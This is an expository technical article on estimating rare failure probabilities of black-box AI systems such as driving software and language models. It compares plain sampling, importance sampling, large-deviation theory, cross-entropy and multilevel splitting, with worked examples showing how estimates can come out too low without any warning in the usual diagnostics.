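# Estimating rare failure probabilities of black-box AI systems with importance sampling

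## Rare failures, plain testing and importance sampling

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with probabilities too small to measure by waiting for the event to happen. It has long been used in queueing, insurance, finance and reliability engineering, and researchers now apply it to AI systems, especially driving software and language models. One of its main tools is importance sampling. The tester runs the system on inputs chosen to make failures common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for that choice. This can reduce the number of tests needed from hundreds of millions to a few hundred, but if done badly it can produce an estimate that is far too low yet appears very precise.

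Even a small failure probability matters when a system handles many messages. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, give the example of ChatGPT, which reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If one response in a million is unsafe, that makes about 2,500 unsafe responses every day. The message count is old and probably too low now. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted 2,627 million messages a day on consumer plans alone in late June 2025. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*, citing CNBC, gives a company figure of over three billion a day across all ChatGPT products.

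Chatterji's team also report that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 per user. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) puts weekly users above 1.2 billion. At 26 messages each, they would send about 4.4 billion messages a day, with 4,400 failures. Newer users may well write less than early ones did, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

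Let X be a random input from the distribution that the system will meet in use, and let S be the set of all inputs on which the system fails. The tester wants to estimate p, the probability that X falls in S. For a self-driving car, X might describe how the surrounding traffic behaves in one scene, and S would contain the scenes that end in a crash. Often the system counts as failing when some measure of risk reaches a threshold, and a higher threshold makes failure rarer. For a language model, the same mathematics applies whether X is a prompt or, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, the response to a fixed prompt, which is random because the model picks its words at random.

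"Black box" is used here as Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) use it in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. The system's logic is unknown or too complicated to analyse, so nobody can write down S, but the tester knows the distribution of the inputs, can change it, and can observe the outputs. This is a fairly generous definition, because outside a simulator somebody first has to model how traffic or users behave. Any error in that model carries over into the estimate, and no sampling method can remove it.

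Sampling estimates how often a system fails by running it many times on random inputs, mostly in simulation. Arief and colleagues review the alternatives for self-driving cars and describe the limits of each. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design is safe, can't handle models this complex. Automated searches find failures but don't measure how often they happen. Standard sets of test scenarios come from crash databases, which only record what human drivers did. Driving on real roads measures the failure rate directly, but dangerous events are so rare that it costs too much.

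### What plain sampling costs

The simplest method, plain sampling, draws n inputs independently from the real distribution, runs the system on each and divides the number of failures by n. Each run scores 1 if the system fails, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. A single score therefore has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and the estimate, which is the average of n scores, has variance p(1 − p)/n.

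An error of 0.0001 would be tiny if p were one half, and hopeless if p is one in a million. So the useful quantity is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p:

relative error = √( (1 − p) / (n·p) )

(Arief and colleagues use the same term for the variance of one run divided by p², which for plain sampling is (1 − p)/p. Their figure is the square of the one here, before any averaging over runs.)

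Setting the relative error to 10% gives n = 100(1 − p)/p. At p = 10⁻⁶ that is about 100 million runs, roughly an hour of ChatGPT's traffic in 2025. Those runs produce about 100 failures, and a random count of 100 typically varies by its square root, which is 10, or 10%. All the precision comes from the failures, and the other 99,999,900 runs are needed only to find them. Liu and colleagues suggest on the order of a million samples for an event with probability around 10⁻⁵. That yields about ten failures and a relative error of 32%, which is enough to estimate little more than the order of magnitude.

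A relative error of 10% still leaves about one chance in three that the estimate is off by more than 10%. Arief and colleagues ask for something stricter, that the estimate miss p by more than a fraction ε of p with probability at most δ. They show that

n ≥ (1 − p) / (p·δ·ε²)

runs are enough. With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, a one-in-a-million failure would take two billion runs. The bound is loose, because it rests on an inequality that holds for nearly any distribution, and the usual normal approximation brings the figure down to about 380 million. No better analysis will get rid of the 1/p, though. When n·p is far below 1, the test almost certainly shows no failures, the estimate is zero, and zero is off by 100%.

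If a system fails once in a million runs, a tester who runs it 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures and reporting a probability of zero. Otherwise, the tester sees at least one failure and reports a probability of at least one in 100,000, which is at least ten times too high. No possible estimate is close to the true probability, even though the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test approaches the true probability.

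### What a clean record proves

A test with no failures gives an estimate of zero, which is not much use, but it also gives an upper limit on the failure probability p. The standard method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. If a test finds k failures in n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance. The lower end is the value at which k or more would have a 2.5% chance, or zero if there were no failures. The calculation uses exact binomial probabilities, so the interval contains the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever p and n are. Ten failures in a million runs give a range from 4.8 to 18.4 per million. One failure in a million runs gives a range from 0.025 to 5.6 per million, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower end.

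With no failures at all, the one-sided version becomes very simple. A system with failure probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the "rule of three": no failures in n runs gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. (The two-sided interval spends only 2.5% on the upper end, so its limit is a bit higher, about 3.7/n.)

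By this rule, a million tests without a failure only lower the upper limit on the failure rate to three in a million, which allows 7,500 failures a day at 2.5 billion messages a day. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once a day, the tester would need 7.5 billion tests without a failure, equal to three full days of traffic. For driving, Arief and colleagues put the human accident rate at around 1.5 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one independent trial, a car would have to cover 200 million miles without an accident to show that it does at least as well.

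The one great strength of these limits is that they require no knowledge of where the failures lie, only independent draws from the real distribution and a reliable way to recognise a failure.

### Changing the distribution

Plain testing uses most of its runs on inputs where the system was never going to fail. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, chosen to produce failures more often.

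Write f(x) for the density of the real distribution, and let h(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Then p is the average of h under f. Now choose another density q, the proposal, and multiply and divide by it:

p = ∫ h(x) f(x) dx = ∫ h(x) · ( f(x)/q(x) ) · q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average under q. So the tester can draw X₁, …, Xₙ from q, run the system on each, and compute

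estimate = (1/n) · Σ w(Xᵢ) h(Xᵢ), where w(x) = f(x)/q(x)

The ratio w is called the weight, or likelihood ratio. If the proposal makes an input a thousand times more common than it really is, that input gets a weight of one thousandth.

Suppose one simulated drive in a thousand takes place on a rainy night, and the car crashes in one in a thousand of those drives and in no others. Then p is one in a million, and plain sampling needs 100 million drives for a relative error of 10%. If half of the simulated drives take place on rainy nights instead, each rainy drive has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. In 200,000 drives, 100,000 are rainy and about 100 of them end in a crash. The estimate is then 100 × 0.002 / 200,000, or one in a million. The relative error is still about 10%, with 500 times fewer drives than plain sampling needs.

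The estimator is unbiased only if q is above zero wherever a failure can really occur. The derivation above proves this for any proposal that meets the condition and any number of draws. If the condition fails, the estimator's average is the probability of the failures that the proposal can reach, which is less than p. For example, if the tester simulates only rainy nights and the car also has a fault that shows up in dry weather, the estimate leaves out the dry-weather crashes, and the tester can't tell from the results that they are missing.

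Unbiasedness is a weak property, as the 100,000 tests above showed, so the choice of proposal comes down to variance. There is an ideal choice, which is the real distribution restricted to failures:

q*(x) = h(x) f(x) / p

Every draw from q* is a failure with weight f/q* = p, so a single run would return exactly p. But the formula for q* contains p, which the tester is trying to find. Drawing from q* directly also requires knowing the failure set. The tester could run plain sampling and keep only the failures, which would be draws from q*, but each would take about 1/p runs, and their weight would still be unknown.

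The ideal proposal is still useful as a yardstick. For any proposal q that covers the failure set, the variance of one weighted draw divided by p² is

∫ q*(x)² / q(x) dx − 1

This is zero when q equals q* and grows as q moves away from it. Multiplying it by 100 gives the number of draws needed for a relative error of 10%. For plain sampling, where q = f, the formula gives (1 − p)/p. The integral gets large when q is small somewhere that q* is not, so a proposal needs many draws if it rarely samples the region where failures are most likely in reality, even if it produces plenty of failures elsewhere.

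### A worked example

Suppose the input is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails whenever the input is 5 or above. The failure probability is then p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, so plain sampling needs about 350 million draws to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

The proposal is the same bell curve shifted so that its centre is at 5, and half the draws now fail. The weight is w(x) = exp(12.5 − 5x), so a draw of exactly 5 counts for 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ and a draw of 6 for 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. A draw of 4.9 counts for zero because it isn't a failure.

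With the centre at c, the average squared weight, counting non-failures as zero, is exp(c²) · Q(5 + c), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal exceeds t. At c = 5 this is 5.49 × 10⁻¹³. Dividing by p² gives 6.68, and subtracting 1 gives the relative variance of a single draw, 5.68. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 570 draws, compared with 350 million for plain testing.

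The advantage grows as failures get rarer. Move the threshold from 5 to 6, and the centre of the proposal with it, and failures become 290 times rarer. Plain sampling then needs 290 times as many draws, around 100 billion. Importance sampling goes from about 570 to about 690. (Arief and colleagues say that an estimator has an "efficiency certificate" when the number of draws it needs grows this slowly, at most polynomially in log(1/p). The term is their own; the rare-event literature calls such an estimator logarithmically or weakly efficient.)

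It would be natural to conclude that the proposal should produce as many failures as possible. Arief and colleagues warn against exactly this, and the example, with the threshold back at 5, shows why they are right:

| Centre of the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.0000287% | 350 million |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 570 |
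| 8 | 99.9% | 46,000 |
| 11 | over 99.9999% | 28 billion |

With the centre at 11, almost every draw is a failure, but the method needs about 80 times as many draws as plain sampling for the same accuracy. This is because 93% of the real failure probability lies between 5 and 5.5, and the proposal lands there only about once in 50 million draws. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because very rare draws with enormous weights offset the underestimate from all the others. A typical run of a thousand draws would include no such draw and would estimate p at less than one in a trillion.

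In this example the best centre is easy to find because the failure set is a half-line with a known starting point. With a black box, the tester has to run the system to learn where the failures are.

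## When importance sampling is provably efficient

In the bell-curve example, importance sampling needed about 570 draws with the failure threshold at 5. Moving both the threshold and the centre of the proposal to 10 lowers the failure probability to 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ but raises the number of draws only to about 1,200. When researchers know the failure set, they can often prove in advance that a method will scale this well, and black-box methods have to be judged against that standard.

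### Two definitions of efficiency

Arief and colleagues' efficiency certificate applies to a family of problems in which the failure probability p falls towards zero as a threshold γ rises. An estimator has the certificate if the number of draws required to estimate p with relative error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, grows at most polynomially in log(1/p). This logarithm only doubles, from 13.8 to 27.6, when p falls from one in a million to one in a trillion. An average of independent weighted draws meets the condition if the relative variance of one draw also grows at most polynomially in log(1/p).

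The definition of logarithmic efficiency, the older term, uses a limit instead. Let Z be the score of one draw, which is its weight if the system fails and zero otherwise. Deo and Murthy (2021), in *Achieving Efficiency in Black-box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-structuring Importance Samplers*, call an estimator logarithmically efficient if

log E[Z²] / log p² → 1 as p → 0

Variance can't be negative, so E[Z²] is at least p², and this limit requires the best possible second moment on a logarithmic scale. Arief and colleagues treat the two definitions as equivalent, but the limit is slightly looser. It only requires the relative variance to grow more slowly than every power of 1/p, and some functions that do so still outgrow every polynomial in log(1/p).

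A stronger property is bounded relative error, meaning that the relative variance stays below a fixed number however rare failures become. The shifted bell curve lacks this property because its relative variance grows roughly in proportion to γ. One proposal that has it starts at the threshold and falls off exponentially, with density γ·exp(−γ(x − γ)). With the threshold at 5, a single draw from this proposal has a relative error of only 7%. But to build it, the tester has to know exactly where failures begin.

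Both definitions describe how the number of draws needed grows as failures get rarer, and neither gives a confidence level for a given run. An estimator that needed (log(1/p))¹⁰ draws would have an efficiency certificate, yet at p = 10⁻⁶ it would need 250 billion draws, whereas plain sampling gets within 10% with 100 million. To know how far to trust one run, the tester needs a numerical bound on the relative variance at the actual p or has to estimate the variance from the draws, which is risky if the proposal puts too little probability on part of the failure set.

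### The most likely failure

The proofs use large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink. Its central quantity is the rate function I(y), which measures how improbable it is for the input to land near y. For a Gaussian input with mean m and covariance matrix Σ,

I(y) = ½ (y − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − m)

This is half the squared distance from the mean, with Σ⁻¹ converting distances into standard deviations and allowing for correlations. The Gaussian density at y is a constant times e^(−I(y)), so the failure with the smallest I is the most likely one. Call it a*. (For other distributions, I(y) is the largest value of s·y − λ(s) over all vectors s, where λ(s) = log E[e^(s·X)].)

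Under suitable conditions, p is roughly e^(−I(a*)), up to a factor that grows only polynomially. In the bell-curve example, a* is 5 and I(a*) is 12.5, so the formula gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. That is 13 times the true probability, too inaccurate to use as an estimate, but the formula captures how fast p falls as the threshold rises.

The natural proposal is then a "tilted" version of the real distribution. The tester multiplies the density by e^(s·x), rescales it to integrate to one, and picks s so that the new mean is a*. For a Gaussian, this shifts the mean to a* and leaves the shape unchanged, with s = Σ⁻¹(a* − m). A gamma distribution stays a gamma distribution, with its rate parameter changed to make the mean a*. *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities* (Sadowsky, 1996) unified and extended earlier proofs that tilting is asymptotically optimal.

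### Why one tilted proposal may not be enough

Under the tilt, the weight of an input x is

w(x) = e^(−I(a*)) · e^(−s·(x − a*))

The first factor is the same for every input. The second is at most 1 on or beyond the plane through a* where s·(x − a*) = 0, so every failure there has a weight of at most e^(−I(a*)). If the Gaussian has independent coordinates with equal variances, this plane is perpendicular to the line from the mean to a*. If all failures lie on or beyond the plane, E[Z²] is at most e^(−2I(a*)), which is about p² apart from the polynomial factor, so the relative variance is under control. Arief and colleagues note that this condition always holds for a convex failure set, because a convex set can't extend behind the plane through its own most likely point.

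For failures behind the plane, the exponent changes sign and the weight grows exponentially with distance. Suppose the system in the bell-curve example fails at 5 and above, and at −6 and below. The second fault adds only about 10⁻⁹ to the failure probability, or 0.3%. With the proposal centred at 5, a draw of 5 has a weight of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, but a draw of −6 has a weight of 3 × 10¹⁸. The relative variance of one draw rises from 5.68 to 1.4 × 10²³, compared with about 3.5 million for plain sampling. The second fault's contribution to E[Z²] would fall to that of the first only if the second fault started at −15, where its probability is around 4 × 10⁻⁵¹.

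The practical harm here is smaller than the variance suggests. The proposal produces a draw of −6 or below about twice in 10²⁸ draws, so every real run would miss the second fault and underestimate the failure probability by 0.3%, which hardly matters. The error would be serious if the second fault were as likely as the first, because a run would still miss it and the estimate would be half the true probability.

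Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that the standard tilt can go wrong in this way. In their examples, its variance can fall more slowly than that of plain sampling as the event gets rarer, and it can also rise or be infinite. Dieker and Mandjes (2005), in *On asymptotically efficient simulation of large deviation probabilities*, describe the examples as variations on two standard problems: a random process crossing a level and a sum of many random variables exceeding a threshold. In each example, the rare event can happen in more than one way. The less likely ways contribute almost nothing to p, so an approximation based on a* leaves them out, but they can still dominate the variance. Glasserman and Wang fixed each example with an estimator that gives those other ways explicit weight. Chan and Lai (2007), in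 *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities*, later did this with mixtures of tilted distributions and proved that the mixtures are asymptotically optimal.

### One component for each dominating point

To build such a mixture, the tester needs to know which failures to centre it on. A dominating set is a collection of failures, none of which can be dropped, such that every failure in S lies on or beyond the plane through at least one of them. Each member, called a dominating point, is the most likely failure on or beyond its plane. In the example with two faults, the dominating points are 5 and −6. A convex failure set has only one dominating point. If the system fails everywhere outside a ball centred on the mean, every point on the ball's surface is a dominating point, because no other surface point lies on or beyond the plane through it.

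Arief and colleagues prove a version of the mixture theorem for a mixture with one tilted component for each dominating point. With Gaussian inputs, each component is the original Gaussian re-centred on its dominating point. Component j gets a fixed share αⱼ of the draws, and the shares can be any positive numbers that add up to one. Under the theorem's assumptions, E[Z²]/p² grows at most polynomially in γ. This bound gives the efficiency certificate when p shrinks exponentially in γ.

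In the two-fault example, splitting the draws equally between a bell curve at 5 and one at −6 reduces the number needed for a 10% relative error from about 10²⁵ to about 1,230. Giving the bell curve at −6 only a tenth of the draws reduces it further, to about 640. That is close to the 570 needed without the second fault, so covering an unlikely fault takes few extra draws once the tester knows where it is.

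The core of the argument is short. Suppose there are J dominating points with equal shares. The density of the mixture is at least 1/J times the density of each component, so the weight of any failure is at most J times what it would be under the component for its own region. That makes every weight at most J·e^(−I(a*)). The average squared weight can't exceed the largest weight times the average weight, and the average weight is p. Dividing by p² gives

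E[Z²]/p² ≤ J · e^(−I(a*)) / p

For the two faults the right-hand side is 26, and the true value is about 13. (Arief and colleagues use a looser bound in their own proof. In place of J it has the sum of 1/αⱼ², which is J³ for equal shares, so 50 components would give a factor of 125,000 where the argument above gives 50.)

The theorem assumes light tails because the tester can only build the proposal if λ(s) is finite for tilts in every direction near s = 0. A log-normal or Pareto input, whose extreme values are much more common than a Gaussian's, has infinite λ(s) for every positive s, so the tester can't tilt it towards large values.

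The monotone failure set is used to bound the ratio e^(−I(a*))/p, which requires that p not be much smaller than e^(−I(a*)). Arief and colleagues assume orthogonal monotonicity, which means that a failing input still fails if any of its coordinates is made more extreme. Since a* is a failure, every input in a small box with a* at its lower corner is also a failure, so p is at least the probability of that box. Two technical conditions keep this probability from being too small: the coordinates of s can grow at most polynomially in γ, and the tilted density near a* can shrink at most polynomially. Without monotonicity, the failure set could be very thin. If the system failed only between 5 and 5.000001, a bell curve correctly centred at 5 would still hit the failure set only about once in 2.5 million draws.

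A monotone set can still have infinitely many dominating points. For example, suppose inputs have two coordinates and a Gaussian distribution centred at the origin. The set of all inputs in the positive quadrant at a distance of γ or more from the origin is monotone, but it has infinitely many dominating points, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The proof of Arief and colleagues extends to inputs whose distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, a common way to model messy data. But each Gaussian in the mixture needs its own set of dominating points, so the proposal can get large.

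The tester also has to know every dominating point, which in practice means knowing the failure set. Even outside black-box settings, constructing a proposal with this kind of guarantee isn't easy in practice, as Choi and Glynn (2025) remark in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*.

### Stretching milder samples

Deo and Murthy found a way to do without the list of dominating points. Their method needs the real density f, a risk function g that the tester can evaluate but not analyse, and a threshold γ at which the system counts as failing. The tester picks a lower level l that the risk exceeds fairly often, draws an input x from the real distribution, and multiplies each coordinate xᵢ by (γ/l) raised to the power

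κᵢ(x) = log(1 + |xᵢ|) / ( ρ · maxⱼ log(1 + |xⱼ|) )

Here ρ is a constant that describes how fast the risk grows far from the origin. The tester then runs the system on the stretched input z. If the system fails, the tester weights the failure by f(z)/f(x) times the factor by which the stretching expands volume around x. Deo and Murthy give an explicit formula for this factor. The estimator is unbiased.

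The exponent κ stretches the largest coordinate most. If γ/l is 4 and ρ is 1, the input (3, 1) becomes (12, 2), so the first coordinate is multiplied by four and the second by two. Deo and Murthy chose this rule because of a property they call self-similarity. As γ grows, the inputs that push the risk above l and those that push it above γ cluster in the same places once suitably rescaled. In one illustration, the risk is the average of two inputs, and it exceeds l with probability 10⁻² and γ with probability 10⁻⁵. With correlated Gaussian inputs, failures occur when both inputs are large. With independent heavier-tailed inputs, they occur when one input is very large and the other is ordinary. The same stretching rule reproduces both patterns without adjustment by the tester.

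With a single Gaussian input that fails at 5 and above, the method amounts to drawing from a bell curve centred at zero but γ/l times as wide. A relative error of 10% then takes about 5,500 draws with l = 1 and about 13,000 with l = 2. This is ten to twenty times as many as with the shifted bell curve, but far fewer than the 350 million required by plain sampling. The wide bell curve also covers the fault at −6 with almost no extra draws, even if nobody knows the fault is there.

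Deo and Murthy assume that the risk function is "asymptotically homogeneous", and don't require the failure set to be monotone or convex. Asymptotic homogeneity means that, far from the origin, the risk grows like the distance to the power ρ, multiplied by a factor that may depend on the direction and is positive in at least one direction. Many neural networks made of ReLU units, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero, satisfy this with ρ = 1 because they become linear far enough out along any ray. Many quadratic functions satisfy it with ρ = 2. Deo and Murthy also assume that all failures at high thresholds lie in a single orthant, a region where each coordinate has a fixed sign. The two-sided example violates this second assumption, but the direct calculation shows that the method still works there.

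The theorem requires the tails of the input distribution to decay in a regular way, as they do for Gaussian, exponential and many correlated distributions. An extension covers log-normal and Pareto inputs, for which tilting is impossible. For all of these, Deo and Murthy prove logarithmic efficiency, the looser of the two definitions of efficiency, whenever l grows more slowly than every power of γ. If l grows like log γ in the bell-curve example, the number of draws needed eventually exceeds every polynomial in log(1/p), but it is still a vanishing fraction of the number plain sampling needs.

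The theorem also assumes a fixed number of inputs, and stretching inputs that don't affect failure makes the estimate less accurate. Making one such Gaussian input five times as wide multiplies the average squared weight by about 3.6, and doing this to nine multiplies it by almost 100,000. The exponent κ stretches the smaller coordinates less, so the actual loss of accuracy should be smaller, but the theorem does not bound it.

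The assumption about the risk function is a bigger problem for testing AI systems. It requires a risk score that keeps rising as the situation gets worse, which rules out scores that level off, such as probabilities, and records of only whether the system failed. The assumption also describes only the limit of very high thresholds. At the threshold the tester cares about, a system may have a fault among ordinary inputs that isn't an exaggerated version of any milder problem. The tester then has no particular reason to expect that stretching milder samples will hit it.

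## How general-purpose samplers can report a probability that is too low

When testers can't write down the failure set, they usually use methods that search for failures while sampling, mainly the cross-entropy method and adaptive multilevel splitting. Both need a risk score g(x) with a failure threshold γ. They start from ordinary inputs and work through a series of lower thresholds until they reach γ. Both are convenient because they require no knowledge of the system's internals. But both can find one kind of failure and miss another, which makes the reported probability too low with no sign of this in the results.

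### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches a family of proposals, such as all bell curves, for the one closest to the ideal proposal q*, the real distribution restricted to failures. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(q*‖q) = ∫ q*(x) log( q*(x)/q(x) ) dx

This is zero when q equals q*, and it gets large when q puts very little probability where q* puts a lot. Only log q depends on the choice of q, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of log q over real failures. At the start the tester has few or no failures to average over, so the method works in rounds:

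1. Draw inputs from the current proposal (in the first round, the real distribution) and run the system on each.
2. Set the next threshold at the score that the riskiest tenth of the draws reach, or at γ if that is lower.
3. Weight these risky draws by f/q as usual, and choose the member of the family that maximises the weighted sum of log q. For a bell curve, the new centre is the weighted mean of the risky draws.
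4. Repeat until the threshold reaches γ. Then draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and compute the ordinary importance sampling estimate.

Sampling from bell curves always gives an unbiased final estimate, but not always an efficient one. According to Arief and colleagues, efficiency depends on how flexible the family of distributions is and on whether the rounds converge to the right member of it. They consider it hard to certify that the usual iterated procedure is efficient.

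A small example shows how each of these can go wrong. The input is a standard normal number, and the system fails when the input is 3 or above (the upper fault) or −2.4 or below (the lower fault). The failure probability is 0.00955, and the lower fault accounts for 86% of it.

Suppose the family contains only bell curves with standard deviation 1. The one closest to q* is centred at −1.88, the average of all real failures. A run of 10,000 draws from it will almost always miss the upper fault and give an estimate 14% too low, even though the search found the best member of the family.

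The rounds can also go in the wrong direction. Suppose the risk score is x for inputs above −2.4 and jumps to 3 at −2.4 and below, so the score does not rise as inputs approach the lower fault. With 1,000 draws in the first round, about eight hit the lower fault. The riskiest hundred draws are those eight and about 92 draws above 1.33, and the mean of all hundred is 1.42. A bell curve centred at 1.42 has about a one in 15,000 chance of producing a draw of −2.4 or less, so the second round will probably contain none. Its riskiest tenth lie above 2.7 and have a weighted mean of 3.0. In the third round, half the draws fail and the search ends. The final proposal almost never reaches the lower fault, even though that fault is the more common one and appeared in the first round.

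The exact divergence would have ruled out this proposal. It is 14.8 for a bell curve centred at 3, compared with 2.9 for the one centred at −1.88 and 4.7 for the real distribution. But the method has to estimate the divergence from its own draws, and if none of them come from the lower fault, the estimate leaves out the term that makes the divergence large.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Splitting doesn't use a proposal at all. It breaks one very small probability into a product of moderate ones:

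P(g ≥ γ) = P(g ≥ γ₁) · P(g ≥ γ₂ | g ≥ γ₁) · … · P(g ≥ γ | g ≥ γ_(K−1))

The tester draws, say, 1,000 inputs from the real distribution, sets γ₁ at the score that the top 100 reach, and discards the rest. The tester then copies the 100 survivors to get back to 1,000 inputs. The copies are identical at first, so the tester moves each one with a Markov chain, usually a version of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. At each step the chain proposes a small random change to the input. If the new input scores below γ₁, the chain stays where it is. Otherwise it accepts the change with probability f(new)/f(old), or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. After enough steps the copies behave like draws from the real distribution restricted to scores of γ₁ or more, and the tester can set γ₂ in the same way.

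A one-in-a-million failure takes six stages of one tenth each. If every stage had 1,000 independent draws, each factor would have a relative error of about 9.5% and the product about 23%. Getting the product down to 10% would take around 5,400 draws per stage, or 32,000 in all, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. (The Markov chain moves add to this, since each one requires running the system again.)

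The theory for splitting is somewhat better than for the cross-entropy method. According to the literature that Arief and colleagues review, splitting is unbiased, its errors are asymptotically normal, and it is "almost" asymptotically optimal in the ideal case where the tester can draw directly from each restricted distribution. If the tester uses a Markov chain instead, the variance depends on how quickly the chain moves through the whole region above the threshold. Arief and colleagues know of no efficiency proof that covers both the splitting and the Metropolis-Hastings moves.

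Splitting does well on the example above because the eight draws from the lower fault already score 3, so they survive every stage and multiply. It can fail when the first sample contains no such draws. Suppose the faults are at 5 and −4 instead, with the same sudden jump in the score at −4. The failure probability is then 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the lower fault accounts for 99% of it. A first stage of 1,000 draws has about a 3% chance of including a draw from the lower fault. In all other runs, every survivor lies above 1.28. A chain starting there would have to cross more than five standard deviations in one step to reach −4, because every input in between scores too low. The final estimate therefore covers only the upper fault and comes out at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is more than 110 times too low.

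About one run in 32 hits the lower fault in the first stage. Such a run typically has one failure in 1,000 draws, so its estimate is about one in a thousand, roughly 30 times too high. The estimator is unbiased, so the average over all runs is correct. If a tester repeats the whole procedure five times to compare the results, there is about an 85% chance that all five runs will miss the lower fault and give the same wrong figure.

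### A theorem about hidden underestimates

Arief and colleagues prove that importance sampling can fail in the same way. In their example, the input is standard normal, and the system fails when the input is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The proposal is a normal distribution centred at γ, so it has no component for the dominating point at −kγ. The failure set is ordinary in that it satisfies their monotonicity assumption on each side of zero, and a mixture with one component per dominating point would be provably efficient.

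According to the theorem, the average squared score divided by p² grows exponentially in γ, so the estimator has no efficiency certificate. But a tester who uses a number of draws n that is only polynomial in γ won't detect this growth. The estimate concentrates around the probability of the upper fault alone, and the chance that it differs from that probability by more than a fraction ε is at most of order γ/(nε²). With high probability, the sample version of the squared-score ratio grows only in proportion to γ, as it would if the lower fault didn't exist.

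The earlier example has γ = 3 and k = 0.8, with a proposal centred at 3. About half of 10,000 draws fail. The estimate is about 0.00135 with a reported standard error of about 2% of that, so the 95% interval is 0.00130 to 0.00140. The true probability is 0.00955, about seven times the estimate. The estimate is too low because the draws almost certainly miss the failures at −2.4 or below. The chance that even one of the 10,000 draws lands there is about 3 in 10,000.

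The true relative variance of a single draw is about 6.5 × 10⁷, compared with 104 for plain sampling. Plain sampling with the same 10,000 draws would find about 95 failures and estimate their probability to within roughly 10%. An equal mixture of bell curves centred at 3 and −2.4 gives estimates centred on the right answer, with a standard error of about 2%.

The comparison with plain sampling is a bit unfair, because estimating a probability of 1% doesn't require importance sampling. With the faults at 5 and −4, plain sampling would see no failures in 10,000 draws about 73% of the time. In those cases it would estimate zero, but with a correct upper limit of 3 in 10,000. A proposal centred at 5 would give 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a reported error of 2.4%, and the output would contain no sign that the true probability is 110 times higher.

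### Why unbiasedness does not help

The estimator with the proposal centred at 3 is unbiased, because a bell curve is above zero everywhere. If 3,000 testers each ran it with 10,000 draws, about 2,999 of them would report something close to 0.00135. The remaining tester would have a draw from the lower fault. A draw at −2.4 has a weight of about 120,000, and draws further out have even larger weights, so this tester would report a probability of 12 or more, and 25 on average. Averaged over all 3,000 runs, that 25 adds about 0.0082, the amount missing from the other estimates.

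The estimates average to the correct probability across runs, but no individual run comes close to it. A tester whose run includes a draw from the lower fault might well suspect a bug and discard the run as an outlier, losing the only evidence that the fault exists. Taking more draws would work in principle, but it takes 30 million draws from the proposal on average to get one from the lower fault, and more than six billion to reduce the relative error to 10%.

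### What the usual diagnostics show

Testers usually check an importance sampling estimate by looking at the spread of the weighted draws. The basic check is the reported relative standard error, computed from the sample variance. There is a simple reason why it can't reveal a problem of this size. The scores are never negative, so the square of their sum is at least the sum of their squares, and it follows that the reported standard error can never exceed 100% of the estimate. The true figure for the 10,000-draw estimate is about 8,000%. No possible set of results could show it. (An earlier conference version, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, bounded the sample ratio of variance to squared mean only by something of order n². By the same arithmetic, any sample that contains a failure satisfies that bound, so the later version of the theorem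 is much more informative.)

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the scores, divided by the sum of their squares. It is roughly the number of equally weighted failures that would provide the same information, and a very low value means that a few draws dominate the estimate.

Pareto-smoothed importance sampling offers a more refined check. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and estimates its shape parameter k̂. The weights have finite variance if the true shape parameter is below 0.5. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) reports useful accuracy for k̂ up to about 0.7 and unreliable error estimates above that. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives the limit now in use, which for S draws is the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S). This limit is 0.5 for 100 draws and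 rises to 0.7 at about 2,200.

These are the typical results for 10,000 draws in the two-fault example, with each check applied to the weighted failures that make up the estimate:

| | Centred at 3 only | Half at 3, half at −2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate (truth: 0.00955) | 0.00135 | 0.00955 |
| Reported relative standard error | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Effective sample size | 2,280 | 1,750 |
| Largest draw's share of the estimate | 0.08% | 0.12% |
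| Pareto k̂ | below 0 | below 0 |

The wrong estimate passes every check, and on most of them it does slightly better than the right one, because the proposal centred at 3 is very well suited to the upper fault and the data contain failures only from that fault. Those failures have weights of at most 0.011, so there is no heavy tail for k̂ to detect.

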